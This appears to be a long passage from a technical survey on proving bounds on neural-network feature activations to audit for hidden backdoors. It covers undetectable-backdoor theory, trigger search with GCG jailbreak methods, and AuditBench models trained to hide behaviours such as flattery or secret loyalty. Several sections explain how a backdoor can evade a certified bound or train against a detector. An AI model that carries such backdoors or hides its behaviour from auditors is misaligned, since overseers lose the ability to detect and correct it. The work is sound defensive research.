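Even when the SDP relaxation is exact for this attack problem, it can be loose for the maximum of a feature. In the two-unit example, which has one hidden layer, the SDP bound is 2.41 but the true maximum is 2. No efficient relaxation can be exact for every feature with one hidden layer unless P equals NP. Two ReLU units can compute $|x_i - x_j|$, and summing these terms over the edges of a graph gives a feature whose maximum on the box $[-1,1]^n$ is twice the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. Zhang also found the relaxation generally loose on the ordinary attack problem, which only requires a wrong classification, even for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

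### Bounding the slope everywhere

Another way to avoid data is to limit how steep a feature can be anywhere. In an earlier paper, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, did this for networks with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v^T\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. The gradient of $f$ is $W^T\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s$ lists the slope of each hidden unit at $x$. If the slopes can take any values between 0 and 1, whether or not a real input produces them, then the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to at most

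$$G = \max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^T W^T \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

No input appears in this formula, so the auditor can relax it to an SDP and solve it once for each feature. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, every pixel is at most ½ away from mid-grey. Therefore

$$f(x) \le f(\text{grey}) + \tfrac12 G$$

for every image. Since $s$ and $t$ range over separate boxes, the SDP overestimates $G$ by at most Grothendieck's constant, about 1.78. Letting the slopes vary freely can lose much more.

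Raghunathan and colleagues trained a digit classifier to keep this bound small and proved that its error rate stays at or below 35% when pixels change by up to 0.1. On a classifier trained with a different certificate, the same method failed to certify 93% of images, whereas their later SDP, solved separately for each image, failed on 20%. They attribute the difference to the gradient bound covering the entire input space, since a network may be flat near real images but steep elsewhere. This coverage is a drawback for certifying robustness near real images, but an auditor looking for unusual inputs needs the steep regions included.

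Chen and colleagues used polynomial optimisation to bound the same kind of quantity, a *Lipschitz constant*. Their limit of 14.56 for one output of a digit classifier means the output never rises more than 7.28 above its value for a mid-grey image.

In general, if $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then everywhere in a ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$

$$f(x) \le f(x_0) + LR.$$

The bound is weak because it uses the steepest slope all the way from the centre to the edge. Take an SAE latent $f(x) = \max(0,\, w^Tx - 30)$ with $\|w\| = 1$, on a ball of radius 32 around zero. Here $L = 1$ and $f(0) = 0$, so the bound is 32. The true maximum is 2, because the latent stays at zero until $w^Tx$ exceeds 30.

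The bound becomes looser with depth if the auditor multiplies the Lipschitz constants of separate layers. Suppose one ReLU layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so multiplying the constants of six alternating layers gives 64. Together, the six layers only set negative coordinates to zero, so their true constant is 1. On the ball of radius 32, the bound on the first output coordinate is 2,048, but the coordinate's actual maximum is 32.

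### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof can give a tighter bound if it uses knowledge of what each part of the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

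In their explanation of the models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows averages for five of them, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
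|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case of some components separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use cheaper approximations for two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy works because attention averages, so a model that answers correctly on certain simple inputs also answers correctly on inputs that mix them. Strategies that use less compute avoid looping over triples of numbers by minimising parts of the calculation separately. This causes the same problem as interval arithmetic, because minimising $p(x,y)$ and $q(y,z)$ separately allows $y$ to take a different value in each. The correction moves the average of $q$ over $z$ into the first part, leaving only a small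 remainder to minimise separately. This doubled the proved accuracy for about the same compute.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices and is almost exactly rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. Replacing the product with a rank-one matrix therefore introduces little error. To save computation, they also tried approximating each of the four matrices before multiplying. They then had to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way, which made the error limit orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

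A bound on average accuracy does not limit a feature's largest activation. But the unexplained part is treated the same way as when an auditor splits $Q$ into an understood part and a remainder, and the remainders would compound across stacked layers in the same way.

Later work extends these proofs to other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a ReLU MLP trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Proofs can also help choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which Wu and colleagues noticed that two published explanations of the same model contradicted each other. In follow-up work on such models, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates part of the process by using network verifiers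 to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Its guarantees cover continuous regions of inputs, but it works only on networks that current verifiers can handle.

### Adding the error of the dictionary

For language models, the explanation usually comes from a learned dictionary such as an SAE. The dictionary's reconstruction error doesn't affect a bound on a latent, because the latent is an explicit function of the internal state $x$. The error matters when an auditor uses the reconstruction $\hat x$ in place of $x$ to prove something about the model.

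Suppose the auditor has shown that $\hat x^TQ\hat x \le t$ for every reconstruction, and that the error $x - \hat x$ never has a length above $\rho$. On a sphere of radius $R$,

$$x^TQx = \hat x^TQ\hat x + (x - \hat x)^TQ(x + \hat x) \le t + \|Q\|\,\rho\,(2R + \rho).$$

If the squared error is 10% of $R^2$, then $\rho = 0.316R$ and the correction is $0.73\,R^2\|Q\|$, where $R^2\|Q\|$ is the largest absolute value the feature can reach on the sphere. Above about 17% squared error, the correction alone exceeds this maximum, and the auditor would get a tighter bound by bounding the feature directly, without the dictionary.

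The calculation also needs the worst-case error, but researchers normally report an average over text. Ladner and Althoff's certified limits are worst-case, but they hold near one sentence and apply to each entry separately. GPT-2's states have 768 entries, so an error of up to 1 in each entry allows an error vector with a length of about 28. The error was generally larger for transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation, than for dictionaries that reconstruct a state.

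Errors also pass from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives the rule for crosscoders, which use a single list of latents to reconstruct many layers at once. If layer $l$ has Lipschitz constant $K_l$ and adds a new error of at most $\tau_l$, the total error satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

With $K_l = 2$, $\tau_l = 1$ and no initial error, the limit after 12 layers is 4,095. The resulting bounds on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model are too loose to prove anything about the whole model, but they are informative within a single MLP layer. Part of $\tau_l$ comes from several latents acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest latent's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the reconstruction loss rose by 20%.

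Ladner and Althoff propose to control the build-up by proving that each block's possible outputs fall inside the region already verified for the next block. So far the verified regions are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A small reconstruction error still doesn't guarantee that the dictionary covers every concept. Ladner and Althoff warn that a dictionary with too few features may never represent an unsafe concept. A concept absent from the SAE's training text, such as a backdoor trigger, may have no direction of its own, in which case part of the model's response to it ends up in the reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large despite further training is a sign of missing features.

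There is some evidence that a dictionary can react to a trigger that was absent from its training data. *Interactions between crosscoder features* studied a story-writing model with a planted trigger, using a crosscoder trained only on text without the trigger. The trigger still produced unusually strong interactions between latents. This is an early result on one small model, and a strong interaction does not establish an upper limit on any latent's activation.

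The choice of features is also partly arbitrary. Ladner and Althoff cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that SAEs trained on untrained models get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A low certified bound on a latent labelled "pathogen" therefore limits that latent's activation, but the model could still represent the concept through directions the latent does not capture.

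### Converting a model to bilinear layers

Developers could avoid much of this by converting a model's MLPs to bilinear form, as Pearce and colleagues did with TinyLlama-1.1B. The exact methods for quadratic features then apply to each converted layer, but the certificate covers only the new model. SwiGLU's gate stays near zero for large negative inputs, while the linear gate that replaces it keeps falling, so the two layers' outputs can differ by any amount. Further training changes the weights to compensate for this on typical text, but it may also remove a backdoor that the original model still contains.

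To transfer a bound back to the original, the auditor would have to prove that the two versions of the feature differ by at most some $\eta$ over the whole domain, and then add $\eta$ to the bound. One can do this without any retraining by replacing each ReLU with a quadratic. If a unit's input stays between $-r$ and $r$, then

$$\max(a, 0) \approx \frac{a^2}{2r} + \frac a2 + \frac r{16},$$

with an error of at most $r/16$, which is the best any quadratic can do. Take a layer with 1,024 inputs on the RMSNorm sphere and 4,096 hidden units whose weight vectors have length 1. Then $r = 32$ and each unit can be off by 2. For a feature that weights every unit by $\tfrac1{64}$ or $-\tfrac1{64}$, the errors could add up to 128. With random weights, the Lipschitz bound on the entire feature is only about 96, so the substitution loses more than the crudest method.

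So the certificate is useful mainly if the developer deploys the converted model and accepts any loss in performance. Even then, ordinary attention layers keep their softmax, so a proof that spans several layers would still need the looser softmax constraints.

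## Whether a bound would reveal a hidden trigger

Suppose a backdoor works by driving a feature above some activation $\tau$, at which later layers start the harmful behaviour. If an auditor can certify a bound below $\tau$, no input in the domain can start the behaviour through this feature, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like. A bound above $\tau$ doesn't show that a trigger exists, because the bound may be loose, or the feature may exceed $\tau$ only in a state that no text or image produces. To confirm the danger, the auditor has to find an actual input that drives the feature above $\tau$, and even then the cause may be an accident of training rather than an attack.

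### A worked example

Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let inputs have length 10. An attacker has added the $v$ term to the feature

$$f(x) = (u^Tx)^2 + 4(v^Tx)^2.$$

In the evaluation data, $(u^Tx)^2$ never exceeds 36 and $(v^Tx)^2$ never exceeds 0.25, so the activation is at most $36 + 4 \times 0.25 = 37$. The largest eigenvalue is 4, so the exact maximum on the sphere is $4 \times 100 = 400$, at $x = \pm 10v$. Random testing would almost certainly miss this maximum, because in 512 dimensions a random point on the sphere has less than one chance in $10^{31}$ of raising the activation above even 100. At least a quarter of the point's squared length would have to lie in the plane of $u$ and $v$.

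Without the $v$ term, the feature is clean. Its highest activation in the data is at most 36, and its exact maximum is 100, at $x = \pm 10u$. An auditor who flagged every feature whose maximum exceeds its highest activation in the data would therefore flag this one too. The ratio between the two is larger for the backdoored feature (10.8 against 2.8), but no fixed ratio works as a test. If the clean feature's highest activation in the data had been 9, its ratio would be about 11.

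A threshold from the later layers is more useful. If those layers respond only to activations above 150, the auditor can clear the clean feature, whose maximum is 100, and has reason to investigate the one whose maximum is 400. If they respond to activations above 50, the auditor can clear neither feature.

The exact calculation also gives the auditor a quantity to monitor. On the sphere, $f(x) \le 100 + 3(v^Tx)^2$, so an activation above 150 requires $(v^Tx)^2$ to be greater than 16.6. An alarm triggered when $(v^Tx)^2$ exceeds 16 would catch every dangerous input and would never go off on the evaluation data. The auditor can install it without knowing whether any real input comes near $10v$.

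### High activations in clean models

Finding a real input with a high activation still doesn't prove sabotage. The masks that Pearce and colleagues built from eigenvectors made ordinary digit classifiers misread images, though nobody had planted anything in them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls such weaknesses "natural backdoors", compares them to software vulnerabilities that programmers create by mistake, and hypothesizes that they are widespread in models trained normally on clean data.

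Natural backdoors are a problem for any detector. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes them as likely to cause false alarms and proposes that a detector's false-positive rate may rise with the number of natural vulnerabilities in the models it examines.

A planted backdoor can also respond to patterns that the attacker never chose. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how to construct other working triggers for a poisoned image classifier without access to the original trigger or the training data. So even if a model has a backdoor, an input that strongly activates a feature may differ from the attacker's trigger.

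Anyone who finds a natural trigger can exploit it, so an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to deploy should treat it as seriously as a planted one. But an auditor checking whether a supplier tampered with the model needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

### How a backdoor can avoid the bound

A low bound on one feature doesn't prevent an attacker from using another. The auditor can bound every output direction of a layer at once with the layer's largest singular value. But this bound must be at least as high as the strongest legitimate feature's activation, so it would not reveal a backdoor whose activations stay in the normal range.

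An attacker can also combine several features without any of them exceeding its bound. Suppose two features are $f_1 = (u_1^Tx)^2$ and $f_2 = (u_2^Tx)^2$, with $u_1$ and $u_2$ perpendicular unit vectors and inputs of length 10, and the next layer multiplies them. In the data each feature reaches 36, but whenever one exceeds 1 the other stays below 1, so the product never exceeds 36. An input with equal components along the two directions and none elsewhere activates both features at 50, which makes the product 2,500. Both activations are still below the certified maximum of 100 for each feature.

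Triggers of this kind are easy to install. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) trained language models to misbehave only when the input contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. An auditor who knows which features interact can bound their product directly, and in the example the bound of 2,500 is exact. Without that knowledge, there are too many combinations to check with compute-intensive methods, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 730 billion triples.

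Third, a backdoor may not depend on any single layer. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted trigger phrases in small language models. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor to work, although the first eight layers together were. When Khilar reset all the weights that the detection method had examined to their values before fine-tuning, the attack still worked 97% of the time. A certificate for a feature at one of those layers would therefore not rule out the behaviour. An auditor would need a joint proof over several layers, and stacking layers makes the bound looser.

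Attackers may also train against the audit. Khilar found that an attacker who added the detection score to the training loss could hide the trigger from the detector without reducing attack success. An attacker could just as easily penalise a feature's largest eigenvalue. But if the penalty brings a valid bound below $\tau$, the feature cannot exceed $\tau$ anywhere in the domain. The attacker would then have to find another route, which would make the bound irrelevant but not false.

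### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model can remove a feature's ordinary behaviour by subtracting the earlier version of the feature from the current one. In the worked example, this leaves $4(v^Tx)^2$. If a bilinear layer reads the same inputs in both versions of the model, the difference between the two versions of a feature is also quadratic, so its top eigenvalue is the largest increase in activation from the earlier version to the current one for any input on the sphere.

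Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who detected the black-diamond backdoor from weights, measured an average difference instead. Their measure is called *tensor similarity*. For two quadratic features with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the average product over standard Gaussian inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^TAx)(x^TBx)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by the two features' root-mean-square activations gives a similarity between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one feature is a positive multiple of the other, even if the two networks arrange their weights differently. For deeper polynomial networks, a layer-by-layer recursion computes the same kind of average without writing out the full polynomial.

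The network in the experiment had one bilinear layer between a linear embedding and a linear output, with no biases or normalisation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 73,000 greyscale images, then continued training after adding the diamond to 10% of the images and relabelling those "9". They compared saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. To score how clearly each measure separated the two periods, they subtracted the average similarity across periods from the average similarity within them.

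| What they compared | Needs the trigger? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | No | 0.09 |
| Raw weights, by cosine similarity | No | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | No | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | No | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | Yes | 0.62 |

These scores show that the network changed, but not that the change was an attack. In another experiment on the same kind of network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues taught the model the digit 9 as a new class, and tensor similarity again separated the model's earlier versions from its later ones. Further training on unchanged data produced no such split in the output for "9". So the measure can distinguish learning something new from training for longer, but a legitimate update could look much like a backdoor.

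Averaging can also hide a large change in a feature's maximum. Suppose a clean feature is the sum of $(u_i^Tx)^2$ over 100 perpendicular directions, and an attacker adds $4(v^Tx)^2$ in a new perpendicular direction. The formula gives a similarity of 0.9985 between the clean and backdoored features, even though the maximum on the sphere of radius 10 has risen from 100 to 400. Conversely, the features $(u^Tx)^2$ and $(v^Tx)^2$ have the same maximum but a similarity of only one third. A worst-case comparison and an average therefore detect different changes. Both take little compute for a single bilinear layer, so an auditor with a reference model could compute both.

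### Undetectable backdoors

An auditor often receives only the finished model, and without an earlier version to compare it with, any audit has theoretical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can find, in polynomial time, even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

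This result limits testing and search, but the weights might still show that a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues proved stronger results for two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. For these, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof for networks with cosine units assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as post-quantum cryptography does. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard.

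*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse PCA result to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR10 and reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The theorem compares backdoored models with clean models that have random noise added to their weights. An auditor with the original weights would see that they had changed, but noise alone would also change them.

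*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even unlimited computation does not help much in detecting certain backdoors. The theorem covers deep networks that take whole-number inputs and have a fixed random first layer compressing $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The best possible detector has an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

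The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one with almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. An exact worst-case calculation would therefore give nearly the same range of results for honest and tampered networks. It would correctly show that both are vulnerable but give almost no evidence of which one had been tampered with.

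*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general contest, in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender must recognise the triggered input when it arrives. With unlimited computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computation, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible when the functions are complex enough for cryptographic obfuscation to hide how they work.

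### Why an efficient certifier must be loose on some clean models

Suppose a feature's true maximum is at most 100 in a family of clean models and at least 400 in a family of backdoored models, and that no efficient algorithm can tell the families apart from their weights. An efficient certifier can be used as a test that calls a model clean if the certified bound is below 400. This test never calls a backdoored model clean, because a valid bound can't be lower than the true maximum.

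If the certifier proved a bound below 400 for a noticeable share of the clean models, the test would distinguish the two families, which contradicts the assumption. The certifier must therefore return at least 400, four times the true maximum, for almost every clean model in the family. This holds for any relaxation that runs in polynomial time.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about robustness. Even if a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, an attacker could produce vulnerable classifiers that no efficient test could distinguish from them. A small change to any input could fool these vulnerable classifiers. The researchers call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certification.

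The argument applies only where someone has proved that two families of models are indistinguishable, and only to a quantity that the backdoor raises. None of the results on undetectable backdoors covers bilinear layers. These results also concern whole families of models, so an auditor might still find a tight bound for a particular trained network.

The closest result for quadratic features is by Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*. They consider large symmetric matrices with random Gaussian entries, scaled so that the top eigenvalue is about 2, and inputs at the corners of a box, scaled to length 1. The true maximum over the corners is about 1.526. They argue that no polynomial-time method can certify an upper bound below 2 for typical matrices of this kind. Their evidence is a set of matrices that appear indistinguishable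 from random ones but have a hidden corner where the value is close to 2. The argument depends on the low-degree method, a widely used but unproven way of predicting which statistical problems are hard.

If Bandeira and colleagues are right, no efficient certifier, including sums of squares of any fixed degree, can improve on the eigenvalue bound's gap of about 1.31 on such matrices. Search can get closer to the true maximum, which is about 1.526. Taking the signs of the top eigenvector's entries gives a corner with a value of about 1.273, and a more complex algorithm gets as close to the maximum as desired, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics. An auditor could therefore find the true maximum and still be unable to prove that no higher value exists.

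### Spheres and sparse inputs

This argument doesn't apply to a quadratic feature on a sphere. An auditor can compute the feature's exact maximum there with one eigenvalue calculation, so two families with different maxima on the sphere can't be indistinguishable. A backdoor that raises the maximum from 100 to 400 must also raise the top eigenvalue, which the auditor will see. The matrices that Bandeira and colleagues constructed have the same eigenvalues with and without the hidden corner, so the maximum on the sphere is about 2 either way. The eigenvalue bound is loose only for the corners.

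The difficulty therefore comes from restricting the domain to more realistic inputs. One natural restriction is *sparsity*, meaning that only a few entries of the input are nonzero. Dictionary activations are sparse, and so is a trigger that changes only a few pixels. Maximising $x^TQx$ over vectors of length 1 with at most $k$ nonzero entries is called *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the direction along which a dataset varies most, and sparse PCA limits that direction to a few variables.

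Suppose $Q$ is the covariance matrix computed from a million random vectors, each with a million independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. Then $x^TQx$ is the variance of these vectors along $x$, which should be about 1 in any direction chosen in advance. But chance fluctuations raise the maximum over all directions, which is the top eigenvalue, to about 4. If $x$ can have only 100 nonzero entries, a standard probability estimate limits the maximum to about 1.11. Now suppose that the true variance along one hidden direction with 100 nonzero entries is 1.2. The maximum over sparse inputs rises to at least about 1.2, but the top eigenvalue stays at about 4, so the eigenvalue bound does not reveal the hidden direction.

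Goldwasser, Choudhary and their colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can detect such a hidden direction if it is weak enough and has at most about $\sqrt d$ nonzero entries in $d$ dimensions. The evidence for this hardness assumption is a link to the *planted clique* problem, which is to detect a group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph. In decades of study, researchers have found no efficient method for that problem when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices.

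Results that don't depend on random matrices are also discouraging. *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (2015) proves that getting arbitrarily close to the maximum is NP-hard, and that the standard semidefinite relaxation can overestimate it by a factor that grows without limit. Approximating the maximum within any constant factor is also hard if the small-set expansion conjecture holds. That conjecture implies the Unique Games Conjecture, so the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't settle it. For random matrices, *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) proves limits on what sum-of-squares methods can certify. Earlier proofs covered only degrees 2 and 4.

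Low-rank features are an exception. *Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) notes that an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists when the rank of $Q$ is constant. For $f(x) = (w^Tx)^2$, the maximum is the sum of the $k$ largest squared entries of $w$. Auditors may therefore be able to use a sparse domain for the features that are easiest to interpret.

Requiring inputs to be non-negative, as dictionary activations are, seems to cause similar trouble. *Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis* (2020) conjectures that for typical random matrices with a top eigenvalue of 2, certifying any upper bound below 2 over non-negative inputs of length 1 takes nearly exponential time. If so, adding this requirement would lower the true maximum for such matrices without lowering the bound that anyone could efficiently prove. The requirement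 is still worth trying because trained features may have more helpful structure than random matrices.

### Backdoors installed through training data

All these undetectable backdoors require control over more than the training labels. The attacker edits the weights, chooses the function directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers can only insert examples into a training set and must rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Kaneko argues that cryptography can't protect a backdoor installed this way.

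The argument assumes that training gets information about the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the model misbehaves on new inputs that contain a trigger and behaves normally on others. Checking whether it misbehaves therefore shows whether an input contains a trigger, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. It also follows that poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

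Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't change this. Kaneko tested two rules on sequences of 16 numbers, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule checked whether the number at a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both attackers and defenders stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

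Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. On each attack, the attackers' and defenders' accuracies, averaged over the four models, differed by at most two percentage points.

The black-diamond backdoor appears to fit Kaneko's conditions. An auditor with as many labelled images as the attacker used, about 7,300 of them stamped, could train a detector for the diamond. In practice one stamped image would probably be enough, because the auditor could see the diamond. The hard part is getting that first image, and the theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the rule, but not detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. The result also excludes poisoned inputs the attacker has optimised using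 the secret.

The result removes one obstacle to certification, because an attacker limited to poisoned labels can't install a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn. But it doesn't prove that poisoned and clean models can be told apart without examples, so it doesn't guarantee that an efficient certifier can give tight bounds on the clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning probably does leave detectable traces, because existing defences based on the spectrum of a model's internal states have found some.

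A bound might also help to supply the missing examples. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender used a trigger-search method to propose inputs and labelled each one by running the suspect model. The defender could reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings from these labels, though rules with three or more strings took roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. At ten strings, most attempts failed. The worst input from an exact bound could be another source of proposals. For an image classifier, the auditor could add a suspicious eigenvector's pattern to ordinary images and test them directly. For a language model, someone would first have to find text that produces a state close to that eigenvector.

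## Comparison with audits that use data or search

Auditors today usually run a model on data, search for inputs that make it misbehave, or look for statistical traces in its weights. They rarely prove bounds. Several of these methods work on far larger models than any certificate has covered, but most cannot rule out that an untested input would make the model misbehave.

### Top-activating examples

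A feature's top-activating examples supply a label and a lower bound on its maximum activation, and both depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by running 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT, an early language model, and studying individual neurons in its last layer. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

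A list of a neuron's top ten sentences looks, on its own, like good evidence for a single concept. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 such lists, but also in 27 of 33 lists for random directions, compared with 4 of 29 lists of randomly chosen sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Part of the explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space and sentences close together there tend to have similar meanings, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other.

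Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two collections, and the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining 62% of cases, every top activation from one collection exceeded every top activation from the other, so an auditor who had only the collection with the lower activations would have underestimated the neuron's maximum.

In image models, the place where a feature is most active can also mislead, because attention mixes information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced activations back to the image patches that caused them. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" described it better.

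A certificate gives an upper limit on a feature's activation instead of a lower bound, but it doesn't solve the problem of labeling the feature. The top eigenvector of a quadratic feature doesn't depend on which texts the auditor collected, but somebody still has to look at real examples to work out what it represents. Data, preferably from several sources, are therefore better for naming features. The naming needs to be automated because an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features (*DECODE*, 2026).

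### Gradient search

An auditor can construct inputs that activate a feature instead of relying on a fixed dataset. For text, a common algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. GCG uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would raise the feature's activation, tries the most promising swaps and keeps the best. The activation on any prompt it finds is a lower bound on the feature's maximum, and others can check it by running the model.

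Search works well on a pure quadratic feature when it can move freely over the sphere, because every local maximum there is also a global maximum and gradient ascent from a random starting point almost surely reaches one. With text, the search can only jump between the isolated states that prompts produce, and it can get stuck where no single swap in the prompt increases the activation.

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested whether defenders could recover planted triggers from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew the attacker's goal, such as making the model answer harmful requests, but had no training data. GCG found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes along the model's internal "refusal direction" found stronger jailbreaks, but no triggers. Hughes and colleagues suspect that first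 derivatives can't distinguish a trigger from another string with the same effect. A scan based on second derivatives, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

They also tested candidates one at a time, using a list of possible triggers and 12,000 random tokens. The planted trigger worked well in most models, but so did many other tokens, because poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the list.

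Certification would not have solved this problem, because no valid upper bound can lie below a feature's dangerous level if many ordinary tokens already push the feature past it. A single jailbreak is enough to show that such a model is unsafe to deploy, and finding one by search takes much less effort than a proof would.

### Audits with sparse autoencoders

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know what to search for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for this situation on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training made it less likely to reveal that behaviour when questioned. An AI agent questions a version and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right.

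The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest features at each token, leaving out lists that had no common theme. It gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool used a second language model to write varied texts for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gain was smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent was also a limiting factor, because it often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given it.

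The SAE tool can list a feature only if one of the 50 prompts activates it. A certificate covers all inputs, but it would not help much here, because the maximum of an ordinary SAE latent on the RMSNorm sphere depends only on its bias and the length of its encoder vector. Ranking thousands of latents by this maximum would mostly sort them by that length and would not show which ones belong to a hidden behaviour.

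Audits conducted only by talking to the model have a different weakness, in that biases the model rarely mentions are harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. When the auditor had no access to the model's internals, the auditor's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned its bias.

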